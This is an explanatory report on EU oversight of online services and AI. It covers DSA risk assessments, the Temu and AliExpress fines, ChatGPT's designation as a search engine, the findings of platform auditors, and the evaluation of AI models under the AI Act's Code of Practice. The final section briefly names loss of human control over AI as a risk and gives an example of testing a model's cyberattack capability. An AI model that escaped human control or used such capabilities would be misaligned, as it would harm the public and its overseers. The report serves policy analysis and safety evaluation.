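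The scores are also hard to compare across companies. Snapchat rated severity on three levels, Pinterest on four, and LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X on five, while Google used no scale. The companies defined severity differently too. X, for example, considered how hard a harm is to undo, while TikTok did not. Pinterest rated its residual risk from illegal content as low, but readers cannot tell from the reports whether that is better or worse than tier 2 on Facebook.

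### What outside readers found

The broadest review of the published reports is the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act*, which covers the 19 services that published in late 2024. The institute welcomed the reports as the first in which major platforms assessed how they might contribute to systemic risks in the EU. But it found that many companies concentrated on what users post and neglected the design of their services. Snapchat's report, for example, spent seven pages on well-being, largely on harmful content. It did not consider Quick Add, a feature that recommended adults to minors, or how disappearing messages or Snapchat's map might encourage excessive use or unwanted contact.

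In *From first to second iteration* (2026), the civil liberties organisation Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy examined how the second batch of risk assessments treated risks to elections and public debate. They reviewed Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, TikTok, X and, for the first time, LinkedIn, and found no substantial progress. The companies still attributed the risks mainly to "bad actors", such as foreign governments that spread false stories. The companies rarely examined whether a feed that ranks posts by engagement might favour divisive political posts without outside manipulation.

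LinkedIn was a partial exception because it considered whether its design might make harm worse, though it largely concluded that its professional character kept the risk down.

Reviewers also found little evidence that the companies' safeguards work. TikTok cited a tool that lets minors and their parents set a daily time limit, but neither TikTok nor its auditor considered whether the tool worked. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, documents from US litigation show that TikTok's own teams expected such tools to make little difference. YouTube was more open and discussed how its design could contribute to behavioural addiction in children, but it did not report whether its own time limits reduce that risk.

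Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy graded the companies against four criteria on a five-point scale from "very weak" to "very strong". One criterion was whether an outsider could assess the effect of a company's safeguards. Meta got "very weak" for this, and Google and LinkedIn got "weak". None of the three scored above the middle grade, "limited", on any criterion.

A third review, ECNL's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments under the Digital Services Act* (2026), examined how Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X assessed risks to fundamental rights in three rounds from 2023 to 2025. ECNL is a civil society organisation that specialises in non-profit law. The companies' reports often ran to more than 100 pages, but ECNL found vague statements, irrelevant or missing data, and little attention to the EU's different regions and languages. It could not tell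 whether the companies' consultations with civil society had changed anything.

Booking.com, which ECNL did not review, describes one risk vaguely. In its 2025 report, quoted by the European Board for Digital Services, the company recognises a risk that "ill-intended users may seek to use" its site to promote illegal products and services, which is true of almost any website that lets people post. Readers would learn more from the number of illegal listings the company found and how long they stayed online.

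Three of the organisations behind these reviews are advocacy groups, and some of what they ask for goes beyond the wording of the DSA, such as figures on the variety of political content in people's feeds. They also read only the public versions, so some of the missing data may be in the confidential ones. But the reviews covered different harms and sets of services, and all found too little evidence that safeguards work.

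Companies could produce that evidence fairly easily. The Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests surveying users and using the combined results of product experiments. For example, a platform that switches off autoplay for a random half of its teenage users can report how much less that half watches at night than the other half.

### How companies now treat generative AI

The 2026 reports contain more about generative AI, software that produces text, images or video. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) searched the reports with an AI tool and compared 12 services on four topics. Some companies had not yet published their reports, and because the tool finds exact words, the search may have missed passages that use other terms.

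In 2025 most companies described AI as an emerging threat. A year later they discussed generative AI under every kind of harm. Google added risks from people using AI while thinking about suicide or self-harm, and from unhealthy relationships with chatbots. AliExpress reported that generative AI makes fake reviews harder to tell from real ones.

Some companies still wrote about AI mainly as something outsiders misuse. X acknowledged that AI lowers the cost of making "synthetic intimate imagery", but it mostly discussed images that people make elsewhere and post on X. X has its own chatbot, Grok, and the Commission is investigating the risk that Grok generated sexual images of people without their consent. Article 34 covers the design of the service as well as its misuse, so an assessment that dealt only with other companies' tools would be incomplete.

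TikTok reported that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether this was all the AI-generated video on the platform. The labels would cover nearly all such videos if TikTok carried 80 million of them, but only a small share if it carried 500 million. TikTok could estimate the total by having people check a random sample of videos.

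Companies seem to respond to official guidance. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and most of the 2026 reports compare the company's practices with them. Snapchat added two risks that relate directly to the guidelines, children under 13 getting onto the service and criminals recruiting children. This supports ECNL's request for similar guidance on which data to disclose. Without it, each company chooses its own measures and has little incentive to choose ones that make it look bad.

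### What the Board drew from the same reports

The DSA requires the Board to publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and the best practices for reducing them. The second report, dated 1 July 2026, draws on the published assessments of 23 platforms and two search engines, as well as audit reports, academic studies, and evidence from national authorities and civil society.

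The European Board for Digital Services is closer to the critics' view of design than to the companies'. It warns that business models aimed at maximising the time people spend on a service may lead companies to design it in ways that aggravate the risks. It connects recommender systems built for this purpose with compulsive use, and lists generative AI features inside the services as a possible danger to minors.

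The Board's report does not rank the risks or name any company whose assessment fell short. For the second year, the Board also declined to call any safeguard "best" or even "good" practice, although it hopes to identify best practices in future. It states that nothing in the report should count as guidance on compliance or an evaluation of it. The report shows that all the services identified illegal content as a risk, but not where such content is most common.

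The Board's first report, from November 2025, had the same limits. Watolla called it largely descriptive and criticised the Board for not showing which sources supported which claims. Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy feared that companies would take it as a sign that small procedural improvements were enough. The Board may have had good reason to be cautious, since the Commission was investigating several of these companies, and a company that had copied an officially approved practice could have cited the approval in its defence. But this caution meant that companies had to wait for an enforcement decision to learn what the authorities considered inadequate.

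### The Temu decision

That decision came on 28 May 2026 and concerned Temu, a Chinese online marketplace. The Commission had designated Temu as a very large platform in May 2024 and opened an investigation five months later, partly into whether Temu had properly assessed the risk of illegal products on its site.

Temu's 2024 risk assessment relied on general information about the risks of online shopping, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission had an independent testing organisation order products from the site as a customer would. A "very high percentage" of the chargers failed basic safety tests. A "high percentage" of the baby toys posed a medium or high risk because they contained too much of certain chemicals or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child.

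The Commission's announcement does not give the exact percentages or explain how the testers chose the products. If they picked items that looked suspicious, the results would overstate how common unsafe chargers and toys are on Temu. But data from EU customs and product safety authorities also showed high failure rates in the categories tested. *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the European consumer organisation BEUC had found similar problems in its own tests. Some toys contained up to 240 times the legal limit of phthalates, chemicals linked to reproductive harm. Together, these findings are strong evidence about toys and chargers, but they do not establish a failure rate for everything Temu sells.

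The Commission found three faults in the 2024 assessment:

- Temu had not based it on specific evidence about its own site, such as public reports and product tests.
- Temu had seriously underestimated how often EU customers were likely to come across illegal items.
- Temu had not properly assessed how its own design could spread these items, including its recommender system and a programme that pays influencers commission on sales.

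The third fault matters because a marketplace can promote products as well as list them. If an unsafe charger is cheap and sells well, the recommender system may show it to more people, and influencers may earn money by promoting it. Catalina Goanta, a researcher at Utrecht University, told Jahangir that the Commission had never before recognised influencer marketing as a risk factor for illegal content under Article 34.

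The Commission fined Temu €200 million, taking into account the nature of the breach, how long it lasted and how many EU users it affected. Temu called the fine disproportionate. It said the decision concerned its first assessment, from 2024, and did not reflect its current systems.

This objection has some merit, since Temu wrote that assessment soon after its designation and without official guidance. But the Commission also relied on an interim assessment from 2025, and a company does not need guidance to consider testing the chargers sold on its site. The July report by the European Board for Digital Services quotes another passage from a 2025 assessment, where Temu warns that some traders from outside the EU may not know EU law well enough. This is plausible, but the passage does not indicate how many such traders there are or how often their products fail.

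Temu then had three months to propose a remedy. The Commission accepted its action plan on 26 October 2026, and The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) lists its five measures. Temu will:

- carry out a risk analysis specific to its own platform
- use "reliable metrics" to find out whether its safeguards reduce the risk
- assess the limits of its content moderation
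- examine whether its recommender systems spread illegal goods
- examine how sellers use its features to promote such goods

Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment covering the six months to 30 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan* (2026). The assessment is therefore due in late February 2027.

### What counts as an adequate assessment

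The three faults suggest that a company must at least use evidence about its own service, estimate realistically how often users encounter the harm, and examine how its own design contributes to it. The action plan adds that the company should measure whether its safeguards work. This requirement has less legal weight for judging other companies' assessments, because the Commission did not list missing measurements among Temu's faults.

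Many of the reports that outside readers criticised would probably struggle to meet this standard. Snap, for instance, largely ignored its own features when it assessed well-being. The standard is also easier to apply to some risks than to others. A laboratory can establish whether a charger is safe, and testing a large enough random sample would show how common unsafe chargers are. No comparable test exists for harm to public debate, because people disagree about what counts as harm and a platform is only one of many influences on debate. A company can still measure some relevant things, such as how often its recommender system shows people false information about voting dates.

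The Temu case also shows that an inadequate assessment discloses little by itself. The public learned about the dangerous chargers and toys from people who bought and tested them, not from Temu's assessment. But the assessment did put Temu's estimate of the risk on record, so the Commission could compare it with the test results and penalise the company for the difference.

### AliExpress and the second case against Temu

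In its next decision, on 20 July 2026, the Commission fined AliExpress, a marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, €550 million for failing to properly assess the risk of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products and failing to reduce it (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). This is the largest fine so far under the DSA.

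In its risk assessment, AliExpress did not adequately examine whether it had enough staff to review potentially illegal products, and it overestimated how well its detection system worked, according to CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*. A company that overestimates its safeguards will publish a residual risk score that is too low, and outsiders who have only the score cannot detect the error.

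The fine covers conduct until at least June 2025, when the Commission accepted AliExpress's commitments to improve its systems (Corder, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*, 2026). AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it did not adequately reflect the company's improvements. The company will reportedly appeal (Lewis Silkin, *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million*, 2026), so a court may eventually rule on how thorough an assessment has to be.

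On 17 November 2026 the Commission announced preliminary findings in a second case against Temu, this one concerning only risk mitigation. The Commission considers Temu's product checks and seller penalties ineffective and its content moderation weak, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*. If it confirms these findings, it can fine Temu up to 6% of its worldwide yearly turnover. The two cases are separate because assessing risks under Article 34 and mitigating them under Article 35 are separate duties, so a company could describe a risk accurately and still break Article 35 by doing too little about it.

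### ChatGPT's first assessment

Because of the August designation, OpenAI must meet the same standard for ChatGPT from January 2027. ChatGPT is now the second-largest of the three designated search engines by declared users. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) puts Google Search at 364 million monthly users and Microsoft's Bing at 119 million.

In its short published reasoning, the European Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to users' prompts, "including by searching the web". Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) had made the legal argument in more detail in *Between search and platform*, six months before the designation. They point out that the DSA's definition of a search engine covers results "in any format", so a written answer can count as much as a list of links. They also cite a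 recital of the AI Act, according to which a chatbot may serve as a search engine if it searches the web and uses the results in its answer.

The Commission designated ChatGPT only as a search engine, but Lorente and Gardhouse also consider it partly a platform, since users can build their own versions of the chatbot. They argue that ChatGPT serves the purpose of a search engine even when it answers without searching, because it learned from a large part of the web during training. This argument stretches the definition of a search engine, which refers to searches of websites, because a model that answers from its parameters does not search any.

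It is therefore unclear how much of ChatGPT the assessment must cover. In *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*, an OpenAI spokesperson told PYMNTS that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service", which suggests that the company will concentrate on that function. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT uses search for 46% of queries. If the duties covered only search, OpenAI could leave out about half of all queries, such as a question about symptoms that the model answers without searching.

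The Commission can ask for more under the DSA, because a service must also assess its "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine argue the chat function may be one of them. Even if it is not, they expect the assessment to cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources, since this affects which news publishers people find. The assessment must also cover advertising, which OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT in Europe in August 2026.

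OpenAI will also have the other duties of a very large service, including a yearly audit and a public archive of its advertisements. It could have to do the extra assessment before a critical change more often than a marketplace would, because AI companies change their products often.

By the standard of the Temu decision, OpenAI would need to assess its risks using evidence about ChatGPT itself rather than rely on general studies of chatbots. For elections, it would need figures such as how often ChatGPT gives wrong voting information in each EU language. The Commission will see the assessment first. If publication takes as long as it did for the first designated services, the public will not be able to read it until spring 2028.

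## How are the largest online services audited, and what have the auditors found?

An outside auditor checks how each very large service carries out its DSA duties, including the risk assessment. The services published 42 of these audits in 2024 and 2025. Most ended in a negative overall opinion, which a single breach is enough to cause. Auditors rarely found a breach of the duties on systemic risks. They usually approved the company's work, often with suggestions, or declined to reach a conclusion because the Commission was already investigating.

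### What the auditor examines

The yearly audit under Article 37 of the DSA covers everything from publishing a contact address to reducing systemic risks, as well as any commitments under codes of conduct. The European Commission set out the procedure in a supplementary law, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024).

Each audit period follows the previous one without a gap. A newly designated service's first period starts four months after the Commission notifies the service of its designation, and the auditor must finish within a year of that start date. ChatGPT's first audit should therefore be complete around the end of 2027.

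Before the auditor starts, the service must describe its internal controls, which are the measures it uses to ensure compliance, such as having a second moderator recheck a sample of decisions. It must also disclose the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance and explain how its algorithms interact. During the audit, it must give the auditor access to all the data the audit requires, including personal data, and to staff, premises, computer systems and test environments. Researchers who audit a platform from outside get almost none of this information or access.

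Auditors do not always get everything they ask for. The consultancy FTI wrote X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), and noted there that it gathered less evidence in some areas because X regarded information as commercially or legally privileged. X also told FTI that it had assessed its data-related risks separately but never produced the assessment, according to Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

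### How sure the auditor has to be

The auditor must reach its conclusions with "reasonable assurance", which the Delegated Regulation defines as a high but not absolute level. It begins by estimating the audit risk, the chance that it will reach a wrong conclusion, for each duty. Three things contribute to this risk, and the ban on showing minors advertising based on profiling illustrates them:

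- Inherent risk comes from the service and the duty themselves. It is high if many teenagers use the platform and its advertising is personalised by default.
- Control risk is the chance that the platform's own checks miss an error, such as an update that switches personalised advertising back on for some minors.
- Detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses the error too, for instance because it looked only at accounts from one country.

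The auditor cannot change inherent risk or control risk, so where these are high it has to gather more evidence to lower detection risk. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) mentions technical faults that occasionally let advertisements reach users under 18.

For each duty, the auditor then chooses one of three conclusions. "Positive" means the service complied, and "negative" means it did not. "Positive with comments" means it complied but the auditor suggests improvements or has remarks about the service's benchmarks. An auditor that cannot reach any of these conclusions with reasonable assurance must explain why.

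The auditor also gives an overall opinion, which is negative if any conclusion is negative. A service that breaks one rule about notifications therefore gets the same overall opinion as one that breaks twenty rules, so readers need the conclusions on individual duties to tell the two services apart.

Auditors can make recommendations with any conclusion other than "positive". The service has one month to set out in an audit implementation report what it will do about them. It may refuse to follow a recommendation, but it must justify the refusal and describe any alternative measures. The service must publish the audit report within three months of the audit's completion, according to the European Union's summary of the rules.

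### How much testing the rules require

For an algorithm such as a recommender system, the auditor must always analyse and test the company's internal controls and analyse the evidence that the service complies, such as documentation, logs and code. The auditor has to test the algorithm itself only if it has reasonable doubts or considers a test necessary; otherwise, it can approve the algorithm without testing it.

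The recitals, which guide the interpretation of the law but create no duties, are more demanding. They suggest that auditors reproduce the company's accuracy figures, test the system in simulated environments, scrape data from the live service and try to make the system fail. For chat functions built on large language models, they suggest that the auditor should choose tests according to how robust the company's controls are, which will matter for ChatGPT.

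For systemic risks, the Delegated Regulation requires auditors to judge substance as well as procedure. They must consider whether the service identified its risks appropriately and whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. They must also compare each risk before and after the service introduced a safeguard. Auditors who did this thoroughly would supply the evidence that outside readers have found missing from the risk assessments.

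Auditors have the most discretion over the audit criteria, which set out what DSA terms such as "timely" and "effective" mean in practice. Under the Delegated Regulation, auditors must base these criteria on the benchmarks that the service discloses. If a service meets its own benchmark but the auditor has reservations about that benchmark, the recitals call for "positive with comments", which is still a pass.

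Facebook's first audit under the Digital Services Act (DSA) made public the benchmarks Facebook used to apply the law. According to Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Facebook defined "timely" handling of complaints as 72 hours. It treated users as frequently posting illegal content after seven infringements in a year and then blocked them for 24 hours in the country concerned, a standard Holznagel calls surprisingly lenient. Facebook's auditor, EY, had agreed in its contract not to give opinions on legal interpretation, and Holznagel found no place in the report where EY questioned Facebook's reading of the DSA.

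### The results so far

Three of the "Big Four" accountancy firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the 19 audits published in 2024. Only two of the audited services, X and AliExpress, had changed auditors by 2025. KPMG compared the 2024 and 2025 rounds of audits.

| | Published in 2024 | Published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
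| Positive conclusions on individual duties | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

In 2025 only Stripchat, a pornographic site, received a fully positive overall opinion. Snapchat's was positive with comments, and the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion.

The fall in negative conclusions suggests that services are complying better, but KPMG's figures make the improvement look clearer than it is. The percentages for each year exclude duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. If an auditor finds a breach one year and declines to conclude the next, the share of negative conclusions falls even if the company has changed nothing. At X, two duties on systemic risk went from a negative conclusion to no conclusion. The two rounds of audits also cover different sets of services. KPMG sells these audits, so it has an interest in showing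 that they lead to improvement.

The duty that services most often broke in 2025 was telling people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how they can challenge it. Auditors reached negative conclusions on this duty in 43% of the reports, up from 15% a year earlier. Several services also failed to publish the accuracy of their automated moderation for each EU language. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the software makes more mistakes in Maltese than in English. For recommender systems, the share of negative conclusions fell from between 13% and 25% in 2024, depending on the duty, to zero in 2025, although many services still explained poorly how much weight their systems give to each factor.

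Auditors of the systemic-risk duties reached the following conclusions in 2025.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Examine how the service's own systems affect them (Article 34(2)) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Keep the supporting documents (Article 34(3)) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
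| Reduce the risks (Article 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors were most confident about whether companies had kept their documents, which is the easiest duty to check. In the first round, X was the only service with a negative conclusion under Article 34 or 35, and four others received no conclusion on the main duties. Albert, who reviewed all 19 reports, found that most auditors checked whether a company had a documented process and had linked each risk to a safeguard, but seldom whether it had judged the risk correctly.

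The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to assess a new feature before launch. They did not name a feature that the company should have assessed. To do so, they would have had to decide what counts as a "critical impact" on the risks.

The third round of audits, for 2025–2026, has a wider scope. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, auditors now also have to check compliance with commitments under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation and with new rules on researchers' access to data. They can use the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on minors as a benchmark. KPMG's comparison covers only the first two rounds, so it cannot show whether the wider scope has led to more negative conclusions.

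### No conclusion while the Commission investigates

Auditors issue a "disclaimer of opinion" when they decline to reach a conclusion. In the first round of audits, EY issued one for 14 of Facebook's duties and KPMG for six of TikTok's, including the main duties on systemic risks and the protection of minors. In each case the Commission was investigating the company.

The auditors argue that the Commission may hold evidence they have not seen. EY wrote that it could not gather enough evidence to conclude whether Facebook complied, because the investigations might "present potentially significant contrary evidence". In *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), BDO similarly reached no conclusion on ten duties because it had too little documentation of why the Commission had opened its proceedings. Both firms belong to the European Contact Group, an association of large accountancy firms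 that recommends withholding a conclusion in many such cases. Albert suspects that the auditors also fear legal claims if the Commission later contradicts them.

Holznagel objects that Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance and makes no exception for duties under investigation. The company can remove sensitive material from the public version of the audit report. EY could not attribute its lack of conclusions to Facebook, since it reported that the company had cooperated fully. FTI reached conclusions in its audit of X even though the Commission was investigating X at the time.

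The Delegated Regulation gives the auditors some support, because it provides for cases in which an auditor cannot reach a conclusion. But the auditor must explain why the evidence is insufficient, and the mere possibility that someone else knows more is a weak reason, since it would apply to almost any audit. The Delegated Regulation also calls for more testing when auditors doubt a company's information, and news of an official investigation ought to raise such doubts. Holznagel's reading therefore seems better, although the Commission had not ruled on the question by December 2025.

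Disclaimers also make the overall opinions confusing. BDO did not find X in breach of any duty it assessed, but it gave X a negative overall opinion because it reached no conclusion on ten other duties. This does not fit the wording of the Delegated Regulation, which requires at least one negative conclusion for a negative opinion. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram also reached no conclusion on some duties, but they gave no overall opinion.

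BDO's report covered 75 duties in all. For a further 14, X reported that the situation that triggers the duty had not arisen in the ten-month period, so BDO checked only how X had designed its procedures. One of these was the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. It is surprising that a social network as large as X had no such users, and BDO could have checked this by testing a sample of accounts.

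### Different tests for the same duty

In the most detailed study of how auditors test algorithms, Solarova and colleagues compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on three duties. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the recommender system ranks content | EY compared the recommendations before and after changing the settings | EY checked that the setting was available and easy to reach | KPMG could not establish that the setting had worked throughout the period |
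| Show minors no advertising based on profiling | EY reported that YouTube sorts minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or figures | EY accepted the age that users state; Meta shows no advertisements to those who say they are minors | Because of the Commission's investigation, KPMG did not examine how TikTok determines age |
| Target no advertising by profiling with sensitive data, such as health or political opinions | EY noted that advertisers cannot select sensitive categories | EY noted that the contract makes advertisers responsible for the data they use | KPMG tested whether the system blocks advertisements that contain forbidden keywords |

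Audit methods also vary within a single firm. EY examined the output of YouTube's recommender system, but only the menu on Facebook and Instagram. Its reports on Facebook and Instagram are almost identical. If Facebook's setting had no effect on the feed, EY's procedure as described would not have revealed it.

None of the tests of sensitive advertising examined who saw the advertisements. Suppose a platform's menu does not let advertisers select people with diabetes but does let them select people interested in blood sugar monitors. An advertisement aimed at the second group would reach mostly people with diabetes, even if it contained no forbidden words. An auditor would have to compare the audiences of different advertisements to detect this.

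The auditors also did not measure the size of effects. EY determined that YouTube's settings "influence" the recommendations, but that would be true even if they changed only one video in a hundred. None of the auditors showed that the option without profiling removes all profiling, rather than only some of the data behind it.

KPMG was more open about what it could not establish. On TikTok's settings, it concluded that it could not obtain enough evidence about all the changes to the recommender systems during the year. Solarova and colleagues observed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while YouTube received positive ones on claims without published evidence. This gives auditors an incentive not to disclose gaps in their evidence. It also seems inconsistent with the Delegated Regulation, under which auditors who lack evidence should reach no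 conclusion, and need reasonable assurance that the company broke the rule to reach a negative one.

The study covers only the public versions of four reports. The confidential annexes may describe better tests, and Solarova and colleagues could not check whether the auditors did everything they described. But Holznagel, who read most of the first reports, also found little sign of broad testing. As an example of what it could have caught, he cites a problem described by campaign groups, who say Facebook and Instagram did not keep a user's choice of a feed without profiling, so users had to select it again. An auditor with a phone could discover this in a few minutes, but EY's reports do not mention it as a problem.

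Holznagel also points to a clause in EY's report on YouTube that gives no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording. EY explained that algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may contain biases, but these risks are a reason to test the algorithms.

### When the auditor and the company disagree

FTI's audit of X shows that auditors can be more critical under the same rules. FTI found that X had not assessed each of its recommender systems for systemic risks and did not measure whether its safeguards worked. X had a policy of leaving some borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people, which it treated only as a safeguard. FTI wanted X to assess the policy as a possible source of risk too, because the posts stay online.

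X and FTI also disagreed about minors. X accepts the age that users enter unless it has evidence to the contrary, and FTI reached a negative conclusion because children can lie about their age. X replied in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) that few of its users are minors, that its measures were proportionate and that the Commission had not yet issued guidance. It added that the DSA does not oblige platforms to collect more personal data to find out who is a minor. X did not adopt FTI's recommendation.

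X was right that there was no official guidance at the time, but the guidelines published in July 2025 supported FTI: a user's own statement of age is not sufficient. BDO's audit of the following year, which ended two weeks before the guidelines appeared, nevertheless gave X a positive conclusion on the same duty, with or without comments. X's safeguards may have improved, or BDO may have applied a lower standard.

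X also refused FTI's recommendations on deceptive design and systemic risks, partly because the Commission was investigating. An investigation can therefore be a reason for one auditor not to reach a conclusion and for a company not to act on another auditor's conclusions.

### How the opinions compare with the Commission's decisions

On 5 December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X. One ground was X's verification badge, which misled users. Another was X's public advertising database, which according to KPMG lacked essential data and was hard to access. The Commission had opened the investigation in December 2023 and told X its preliminary view on 12 July 2024, as described in Slaughter and May's *European Commission finds X in breach of the DSA*. FTI finished its audit about six weeks later, so FTI could have known of the Commission's concerns.

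FTI partly anticipated the decision's findings on deceptive design. It found that X had no established and repeatable process for spotting designs that deceive users. But FTI was criticizing X's procedures, and the summary of its findings does not mention the badge.

FTI was mostly wrong about X's advertising database by the Commission's standard. It concluded that X maintained the database as required and that the database contained the required information. It did warn that users might find the database impractical to search, which is close to the Commission's complaint about access. Checking for missing data should have been one of the easier parts of the audit, because the DSA lists what each entry must contain.

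The preliminary findings also covered researchers' access to data. FTI's summary discusses requests from authorities and from regulator-approved researchers, neither of which X had yet received. It does not discuss researchers' separate right to use publicly available data. BDO's 2025 audit cannot be compared with the decision because BDO reached no conclusion on ten duties, including those on all three subjects.

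The Commission's July 2026 decision against AliExpress concerned how the company assessed and reduced the risk of illegal products. In the first audit, KPMG had issued a disclaimer on those duties, meaning that it gave no opinion on whether AliExpress met them. Readers of the audit therefore had no warning that AliExpress overestimated its detection system, although KPMG had the right to examine the system and question staff.

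The Commission fined Temu in May 2026 over its risk assessment, but the first two rounds of audits include no Temu audit to compare with that decision. Neither Temu nor the pornographic site XNXX had published an audit by December 2025, though they were not necessarily late. The Commission designated Temu on 31 May 2024, so its first audit period began around the end of September 2024. The auditor then had a year to report, and Temu had three more months to publish.

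The sharpest contradiction concerns Stripchat, whose 2025 audit was fully positive. That result implies that the auditor found no breach of any duty it assessed, including the protection of minors. The Commission's preliminary view is the opposite, according to SCL's *European Commission preliminarily finds Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos in breach*. The Commission considers self-declared age ineffective and doubts that blurred pages and warning labels keep children out. Pornhub's 2025 audit was negative overall, which fits the Commission's view better. However, a breach of any duty could have caused that result, so the result alone does not show that the auditor rejected Pornhub's approach to minors. The companies can still answer the Commission's preliminary findings.

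These comparisons are too few to calculate how often auditors are right, and they mainly cover services that the Commission chose to investigate, where problems were most likely. But an audit is most useful when something is wrong, and no auditor in these cases clearly identified the breach that the Commission later found.

### Are the auditors to blame?

The auditors' best defence is that nobody had told them what compliance with Articles 34 and 35 looks like. Accountants can check a company's accounts against detailed standards that the profession has developed over decades. Under the DSA, auditors must judge whether a platform has properly assessed its effects on public debate, and two competent people could disagree about the answer. BDO warns in its report that risk assessment is inherently a matter of judgement and that different acceptable methods can give materially different results.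 KPMG also thinks further guidance is necessary. An auditor that invents its own standard may be unfair to its client if the standard is strict, or mislead the public if it is lenient.

Holznagel replies that this judgement is the auditor's job. Auditors who check Facebook only against its own definitions certify only that it follows its own rules. He accepts that auditors would sometimes interpret the law differently, as lower courts do, but thinks their disagreements would help regulators and companies work out what the DSA requires.

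Auditors lacked benchmarks in the first round, so their caution about public debate was reasonable. But that doesn't justify failing to check whether a setting keeps working after the user closes the app, or stopping work on a duty because the Commission is investigating. The lack of benchmarks is also becoming a weaker excuse, because auditors have had guidelines on minors since July 2025 and the Temu decision shows that a risk assessment needs evidence about the service itself. The decision came too late to guide most of the third round, but auditors can apply it in the fourth.

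Auditors could also publish more without any new guidance. If EY had reported how many accounts it used to test YouTube's settings and how far the recommendations changed, readers could have judged whether the "influence" was large.

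## How are general-purpose AI models assessed from outside?

The DSA requires very large services to hire outside auditors, but the AI Act does not require this of companies that make large language models. Article 55 requires the makers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and a voluntary code of practice also calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions. METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced models, has produced some of the most detailed outside reviews so far, though EU law did not require them.

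### Why a model gets no CE mark

Conformity assessment compares a system with requirements that depend on its purpose, and a language model has no single purpose. The Act regulates models in a separate chapter. No notified body examines them, and their providers need no approval before release. If a company builds a high-risk system on a model, only that system goes through conformity assessment.

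Article 53, in the text that Osborne Clarke marked up, gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties:

- write technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and give it to the authorities on request
- explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, such as the developer of the hiring tool
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
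- publish a summary of the content it used for training

A provider that releases its model under an open licence and publishes the parameters is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do something harmful. The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. These duties apply to the models behind ChatGPT regardless of what duties apply to ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA. Article 55 does not specify who does the testing, so a provider could use only its own staff.

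### What the Code of Practice adds

The Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* on 10 July 2025 to describe to providers what "state of the art" means. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure advanced models. The chapter's listed authors are the chairs and vice-chairs of the expert groups that drafted it (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

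A company that signs the chapter must first write a framework describing how it will manage systemic risk. The framework must cover at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each one, the company defines tiers of risk, usually in terms of what a model can do, and decides in advance what level it will accept. A template that METR (2025) released for companies to copy also has a section for estimating when their models will reach the higher tiers.

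Suppose a company defines its cyberattack risk tier as the ability to break into well-defended networks without human help. It builds 20 practice networks, and its model breaks into two. The company must decide whether this result puts the model below the tier, and it must leave a safety margin because its testers may not have found everything the model can do. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to add safeguards or withhold the model.

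An outside evaluator can establish that the model broke into two of 20 networks, or that it breaks into nine when given better instructions. But as with the hiring tool, the company decides how many break-ins are acceptable, at least until the AI Office objects.

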